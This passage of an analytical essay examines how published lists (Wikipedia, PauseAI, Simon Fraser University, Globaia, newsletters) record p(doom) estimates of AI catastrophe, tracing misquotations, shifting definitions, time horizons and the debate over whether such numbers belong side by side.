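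Hinton's row improved for a similar reason. In June 2025 it had only ">50%". By August, *P(doom)* gave two figures from the same interview: 10–20% "all-things-considered" and over 50% as an "independent impression". An independent impression leaves out other people's opinions, as Rohin Shah's 5% did, but Shah had no second figure. Taking those opinions into account cuts Hinton's estimate by more than half. The 10–20% is the figure to compare with other people's unconditional estimates, and it equals Musk's. Keeping both figures is right because the gap between them is informative, but it makes the row impossible to sort by size.

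Editors also combined two figures from Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, into a range that he never gave himself. One comes from his reply to a campaign group's list in March 2024 and the other from a news article that June. The implied chances of survival, one in 1,000 and one in 100 million, differ by a factor of 100,000, although the range looks narrow when written as risk (99.9% to 99.999999%).

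Editors have handled multiple figures from the same person in at least four ways. They overwrote Buterin's earlier figure, listed Hinton's figures side by side, merged Yampolskiy's, and put Hendrycks's earlier 20% in a footnote. A footnote is best when someone has actually changed their estimate, because readers see the current figure first and can still find the old one.

### Who gets a row

In 2025 and early 2026, the heading above the table was "Notable P(doom) values". Wikipedia asks editors to give lists clear and objective criteria for membership, but "notable" is a weak criterion, and the result is a list of well-known people. The table has a row for Destiny, a live streamer who comments on politics, but none for Rohin Shah, Katja Grace or Joseph Carlsmith, whose six-step calculation is among the best documented estimates of AI risk.

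Who gets asked also matters. The references for Buterin, Destiny, Andrew Critch and David Duvenaud all cite Doom Debates, a show on which Liron Shapira discusses AI risk with guests. People willing to spend an hour on the subject may well have stronger views on it than their colleagues.

Comparing the table with the survey in the article's introduction suggests that the table is unrepresentative. Half of the AI researchers in the survey answered 5% or less. Only seven of the 37 people in the table other than Altman and Hassabis are at 5% or below, using the midpoints of ranges. The comparison is rough because the estimates are for different events, but differing definitions alone probably don't explain such a large gap.

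Editors have added some entries and later removed them. In June 2025, *P(doom)* listed Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, at 0%. By August, the entry had a note explaining that he rejected the idea of an existential catastrophe from AI because he did not consider human extinction necessarily bad. His 0% was a judgement about what counts as doom, and he could have given it even if he expected AI to replace humanity. Next to Andreessen's 0%, it looked like a confident prediction that humanity would survive. The row was gone by March 2026, which was probably an improvement.

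That month, *P(doom)* had a row for Roko Mijic, known for a thought experiment about a vengeful AI, with a p(doom) of minus 60% to minus 50%. Unlike Tallinn's minus 4,050% in the Metaforecast data, this entry was faithful to its source, a post in which Mijic wrote that his p(doom) was "negative 50%". He may have meant that AI lowers the total risk to humanity, which would be a sensible claim about the difference between two probabilities, but a probability itself cannot be negative. Editors had removed the row by December.

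### The case for the format

Mijic's row had a reference, which is Wikipedia's most basic requirement. References do not guarantee that a number makes sense, but they are still the table's greatest strength. Readers can find nearly every error described here because the source is one click away, and in several cases the footnote next to the figure is enough. AI Impacts' table, by contrast, cites a private conversation for one estimate.

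The table is also more up to date than earlier compilations. Five of its rows are from 2026, the latest from late October, and it includes Christiano's 2023 figures, which AI Impacts missed. The corrections to the entries for Altman, Bengio, Hinton and Karnofsky all made them more faithful to the sources, and none needed a curator's approval. Legg's date is wrong by 14 years, but anyone who notices the error can correct it.

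The table's remaining weakness is its design. Editors have already found the event, condition or time horizon for several rows, but they put these details in footnotes, which are lost when people copy or sort the table. A column headed "What the figure covers" could easily replace the photographs. It would also make the gaps visible, because an empty cell next to "50%" would show readers that nobody knows what the 50% refers to.

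Corrections on Wikipedia do not reach the copies that other websites make of its articles. One copy of the June 2025 version still lists Altman at over 50%, based on a remark that Wikipedia's editors stopped using more than a year ago.

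## Lists by campaigners, academics and journalists, 2023–2026

PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in the development of more powerful AI, publishes a list of p(doom) estimates on its website. Roman Yampolskiy's highest figure in Wikipedia's p(doom) table came from his reply to that list, and Yann LeCun's figure probably originated in the list too.

### Whom PauseAI admits

The current version of PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* has 31 rows, covering 22 people, four groups and five dangers other than AI, such as Russian roulette. PauseAI gives no rule for inclusion. The people are mostly AI researchers and company heads, but they also include Lina Khan, the blogger Scott Alexander and PauseAI's own founder, Joep Meindertsma.

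PauseAI uses p(doom) for the chance that AI leads to "very bad outcomes", such as human extinction. Its other examples are an AI takeover, a new biological weapon that kills a large part of the population, a social collapse after a cyberattack, and a nuclear war caused by AI. It warns that people define the term differently and often leave out the time horizon, "which makes comparing a bit difficult", but it sorts people by the size of their estimates, which encourages readers to compare them. The index on PauseAI's *About Us* page describes the list more narrowly, as researchers' views on how likely AI is to cause human extinction.

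The four groups are hard to compare with the individuals. The "AI engineer" entry looks like one person's estimate but is the mean of a survey whose method, PauseAI notes, may be flawed. PauseAI also uses the mean for machine learning researchers, which *P(doom)* gives as 14.4% for the 2023 survey, compared with a median of 5%. The mean puts the researchers just above Vitalik Buterin, while the median would put them near the bottom of the list, around Nate Silver's 5–10%.

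The list includes the other dangers for scale. One pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers, gives a 17% chance of death. Ten pulls give 84% if the player spins the cylinder each time, so that row is just above Dan Hendrycks, whom Wikipedia lists at over 80%. The rest are a gunshot wound to the chest, a year of weekly BASE jumps and the yearly risk of a shark attack. These comparisons help readers who have no feel for percentages, but each specifies a danger and the exposure to it, which most of the estimates next to them don't.

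One of the most useful notes, in Meindertsma's row, is that the 60% chance of avoiding doom "consists largely of 'we can pause'". His 40% therefore already allows for a pause, and he would presumably put the risk much higher without one. The French version, Pause IA's *Classement p(doom) des scientifiques*, mistranslates this note so that the remaining 60% "consider" that we can pause, as if 60% were a share of people polled. Its title also calls the list a ranking of scientists, although the list still includes Khan, Buterin and Elon Musk.

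### How the entries changed

Several older versions of the list survive. The earliest has a row for Buterin, who posted his figure in late November 2023, and none for Yampolskiy, who posted his in March 2024, so it probably dates from the months in between. The notes on some entries changed considerably after that:

| Entry | Earliest version | Later version | Current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Extinction in the next 30 years "if unregulated" | "Wipe out humanity in the next 20 years" | "Kinda 50-50" on good outcomes, earlier 10% |
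| Paul Christiano | Cumulative risks reach 50% with human-level AI | Same note | No note |
| Vitalik Buterin | "Specifically means AI takeover" | No note | No note |
| Machine learning researchers | 2022 survey, median 5% | 2023 survey, medians 5–10% | Mean of 2023 survey, medians 5–10% |

The first change to Hinton's entry removed its condition and cut its time horizon by a third. The latest removed the horizon altogether and moved him well up the list. But a 50% chance of a good outcome does not imply a 50% chance of doom, because some outcomes are neither. The note says only that he gave the figure "recently". In September 2026, Scribner (2026) reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that Hinton had put the risk at 10–20% in a CNN interview the month before and had called such numbers wild guesses.

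PauseAI moved Christiano even further without a note explaining why. It first placed him between Khan and Dario Amodei, where the estimates are around 15%, and later above Meindertsma's 40%. His 2023 restatement includes figures that fit either position, depending on whether doom means an AI takeover or any irreversible damage to humanity's future. A reader who compared the two versions would think he had become much more pessimistic.

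PauseAI also improved the list by linking each percentage to its source. It reversed the order too, so visitors now see Yampolskiy's near-certainty first instead of LeCun's near-zero. The new order suits a page that ends with an appeal to join PauseAI, but it could give a skewed impression to readers who look only at the top few rows.

### Yampolskiy's nines

On 12 March 2024 Yampolskiy posted on X, "I am at 99.999999%", with a link to PauseAI's list. He is missing from the list's two earliest surviving versions and appears at the extreme end of the next one. So the list prompted an estimate that its compilers then apparently added. Wikipedia's editors later cited the post too, for the upper end of the range in his row.

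He or the people reporting on him have used several other numbers. Altchek, in *Why this AI researcher thinks there's a 99.9% chance*, gave the lower end of Wikipedia's range. Shapira's *Sitemap* for his show Doom Debates lists an episode with 99.999% in its title, and Scribner gives 99.99%. Nobody could have evidence that distinguishes these figures, and the number of nines probably reflects emphasis. A compiler could enter "at or above 99.9%" and list the variants in a note.

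PauseAI's list also reached Wikipedia through the press. An April 2024 TechRadar article, *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*, lists Yampolskiy's estimate as 99.999999%, Hinton's as 10% "in the next 20 years" and LeCun's as "<0.01%, or less likely than an asteroid wiping us out". PauseAI was very likely the source, because the wording is close to its notes at the time and the article ends with a link to a list of p(doom) values.

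Wikipedia cites this article for LeCun. Its footnote puts "Less likely than an asteroid wiping us out" in quotation marks, but those words are TechRadar's paraphrase, and PauseAI's note gives only "less likely than an asteroid". LeCun may have said something similar. In 2026, according to Scribner, he called doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which allows for a much higher probability than the asteroid comparison does.

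### Sorting people by their reasons

Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* is a chart that accompanies a book on AI and human extinction by William Leiss and Richard Smith. Its compilers collected figures from interviews, surveys and public statements, and sorted the people into four groups:

- Tractable: external control of AI is enough.
- Serious: people can solve the problem with effort.
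- Severe: external control is inadequate.
- Near-certain: nobody can solve alignment.

The group recorded in this field gives a reason for the estimate, whereas a method tag such as "personal judgement" only describes how someone produced it. Knowing the reason helps readers work out what evidence should change the estimate. For instance, a successful test of a method for controlling AI should matter a great deal to people in the third group and very little to those in the fourth.

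The compilers write that they grouped people by their reasoning, "not by the numbers alone", but they give no rule for this. "Near-certain" describes a probability and "alignment unsolvable" describes a reason, and a person can fit one description without the other. Someone might think that nobody can align superintelligence but still have a fairly low p(doom) because they expect governments to stop anyone from building it. Meindertsma's 40% depends on a hope of this kind. Without a written rule, another coder could put such a person in a different group, and readers could not tell which grouping was wrong.

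The second field is a dot that marks a conflict of interest. According to the legend, the dot marks people who build or fund the systems in question, but according to the note below the chart, it marks those who lead or co-founded companies that build frontier AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic but neither founded nor runs the company, might get a dot under the first definition but would not under the second. The same applies to an outside investor.

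The dot usefully shows who has money or a career at stake, and the compilers say it is not an accusation of dishonesty. But readers can't tell from it whether to adjust an estimate up or down. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of hyping their products to raise their valuations and attract regulation that favours them, which would push estimates up. The same article quotes a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, as saying that executives tone down their wording in the press to sound sensible, which would push estimates down. Neither definition covers campaigners or people who write books on extinction, though they have interests too.

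### Globaia and the 10% without a date

Globaia's *How It Could Go*, a set of interactive charts, has the strictest inclusion rule of these lists. It plots only numbers that people stated themselves, and its compilers removed any they could not trace to the person's own words. People who have spoken about the risk without giving a number appear in a separate band with a quotation. Demis Hassabis, who had refused to put a probability on the risk, would fit better there than under Wikipedia's ">0%".

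On Globaia's chart, the shape of each marker shows which of four events the estimate covers: AI kills everyone, AI ends or permanently subjugates humanity, humanity loses control of AI, or things go very badly. A dashed arrow indicates a revised estimate, and a hollow marker indicates a second figure from the same source. The chart shows much of the information that Wikipedia's editors put in footnotes.

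Like PauseAI, Globaia compares the estimates with other dangers, using the safety limits for technologies such as dams. Most of those limits are yearly, so it converts estimates for 2100 to yearly rates, assuming constant risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and AI experts put it at 3%. Over 75 years, these come to about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2,500 a year. The limit for a single existing dam is 1 in 10,000 a year, so the experts' rate is four times the limit and the superforecasters' is half of it.

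Globaia says it follows a 2026 Lancet Commission on global threats to health that converted the same tournament answers into yearly risk. None of the other compilations mentions this, so the attribution is unconfirmed. The arithmetic is correct either way. The forecasters answered in 2022 about the next 78 years, but using 78 in the calculation changes neither result noticeably.

A newer survey of 1,580 AI researchers, run in December 2024, has a median of 10%. Globaia declines to convert it to an annual risk because the question set no date. That is the right decision, since the result would depend on the period chosen. Spread over ten years, 10% is about 1 in 95 a year, more than a hundred times the limit for the dam, while over a century it is about 1 in 950 a year, or about ten times the limit.

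Globaia is less careful when it says that the median researcher's figure doubled between the 2023 and 2024 surveys. PauseAI notes that the 2023 medians ranged from 5% to 10% depending on how the question was worded. The figure doubled only if both numbers come from the same wording of the question.

### "Within the next decade" becomes "by 2030"

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hubinger replied in support and wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Coxon's "decade" ends around 2030, while Hubinger's most naturally means the ten years from his post, to September 2036.

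Many reports gave Hubinger's estimate accurately. Fortune (2026) only spelled out the symbols, as "greater than 10 percent within the next decade", and Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quoted the sentence as written. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, also quoted it in full, but the headline dropped "more than", and the opening paragraph said the risk applied "without proper safeguards", a condition Hubinger had not set. A compiler who worked from that paragraph would have wrongly recorded the estimate as conditional.

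Others merged the two posts. Axios opened its article by saying that three researchers had warned AI could destroy humans "this decade". Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributed Hubinger's number to Coxon and combined it with Coxon's date, although the summary under the headline reports both men's statements correctly. Shendruk (2026), in the newsletter article *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger correctly but a few lines later restated his estimate as a greater than 10% chance "that AI will destroy us by 2030".

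The change more than doubles the risk. If the risk were constant over time, 10% over ten years would mean about 4.4% by the end of 2030, whereas 10% by the end of 2030 would mean about 22% over the full ten years. Hubinger probably expected even less than 4.4% by that date, since according to Maxwell he considers the risk from existing models low and worries about future systems that improve themselves.

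### The newsletter's table

Shendruk's article also has a table of five p(doom) figures, without a source. It gives Musk 10–30%, where Wikipedia had 10–20% in December 2026. Older copies of Wikipedia's article show where the table probably came from:

| Person | Newsletter, September 2026 | Wikipedia, August 2025 | Wikipedia, March 2026 | Wikipedia, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | >0% | No row | >0% | >0% |
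| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | 10–25% | 10–25% | 10–25% |
| Elon Musk | 10–30% | 10–30% | 10–30% | 10–20% |
| Dan Hendrycks | >80% | >80% | >80% | >80% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | >95% | >95% | >95% | >95% |

All five figures match the March 2026 version. The descriptions are also close, and the newsletter introduces Yudkowsky as the author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which *P(doom)* did not yet mention in August 2025. PauseAI's list is a much less likely source, because it has no row for Altman and lists Yudkowsky as the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Shendruk therefore almost certainly used a version of Wikipedia's table from after August 2025 but before the correction of Musk's row.

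TechRadar quotes Musk as saying the chance of AI ending humanity is "about 10% or 20% or something like that". Wikipedia had listed his estimate as 10–30%, citing an article with "20%" in its headline. Its editors have since corrected the row, but the newsletter still gives 10–30% and defines p(doom) as human extinction. That definition also does not fit Amodei's row, because he was talking about things going "really, really badly".

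Amodei's figure varied even within Axios. In pieces published there on 9 September 2026, Scribner gave it as 10–25%, while *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gave the 25% that Amodei had told Axios a year earlier.

### Should the numbers share a list?

Isaac King argues in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) that people should drop the term because it covers too many events. It can mean that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, soon after someone builds human-level AI, or soon after someone builds superintelligence. These events can have very different probabilities, and people disagree about them for different reasons. Disagreement about the first may depend on whether current language models can lead to human-level AI, while disagreement about the last may depend on how hard it is to align a superintelligence. King is writing about the term,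 but the argument applies more strongly to a list, where the numbers appear side by side and the people who gave them cannot explain what they meant.

A comment below King's post illustrates this confusion with two hypothetical people who both think AI will very probably take control from humanity without killing everyone. One counts that as doom and says 90%, while the other counts only extinction and says 5%. They would be near opposite ends of PauseAI's list, although they expect the same future.

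Liron Shapira, who asks his guests on Doom Debates for their p(doom), defended the question in reply to a later post that made a similar case. He granted that if nearly everyone were between 10% and 90%, arguing over 30% or 70% would be a waste of time. But more than a third of his guests either reject the idea of putting a probability on doom or give something like 0.1%. When Max Tegmark debated the policy writer Dean Ball, Tegmark said over 90% and Ball under 0.1%, and Shapira thinks this difference explains most of their disagreement about policy. He values the answer at about one bit of information, as much as a single yes or no.

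Wikipedia's table roughly supports this modest claim. If we leave out Altman and Hassabis and use the midpoints of ranges, 24 of the 37 figures are between 10% and 90%, nine are lower and four are higher. If about a third of people are outside 10–90%, learning whether someone is inside it gives 0.9 bits of information. The table can therefore separate three broad camps, but nobody should use it to rank the 24 people in the middle.

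But Shapira calls the number a starting point, and he can use the rest of the episode to find out what a guest means by it. He would soon learn that the person who said 5% expects AI to take control. A reader of a list can't ask, and would put that person in the wrong camp. King's objection therefore applies more strongly to lists than to the question. Another participant in the same discussion objected that "I'm worried about AI risk" is no clearer than a p(doom) of 50%. The post's author replied that vagueness does little harm when people notice it, but that a percentage makes vagueness easy to miss.

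*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of Yudkowsky's book, reports experts' warnings but expresses concern about assigning a p(doom). Shendruk goes further and calls such a number "a hunch with a percent sign", which no definition would improve. Harford, an economist and columnist, asks what people hope to achieve by exchanging these figures, and suggests that common purposes of forecasts are small talk, attention and reputation. He contrasts these with the approach of the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who insists that a forecast specify a measurable event and a deadline.

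Harford describes a new project of this kind, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of specified disasters. They put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. These estimates may be no more accurate than Hubinger's, but they are easy to compare with it. Extinction would also kill a billion people, so if the forecasters are right, the chance that AI causes extinction by 2036 must be under 5%. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% contradicts this. Most pairs of rows on PauseAI's list are too vague to contradict each other.
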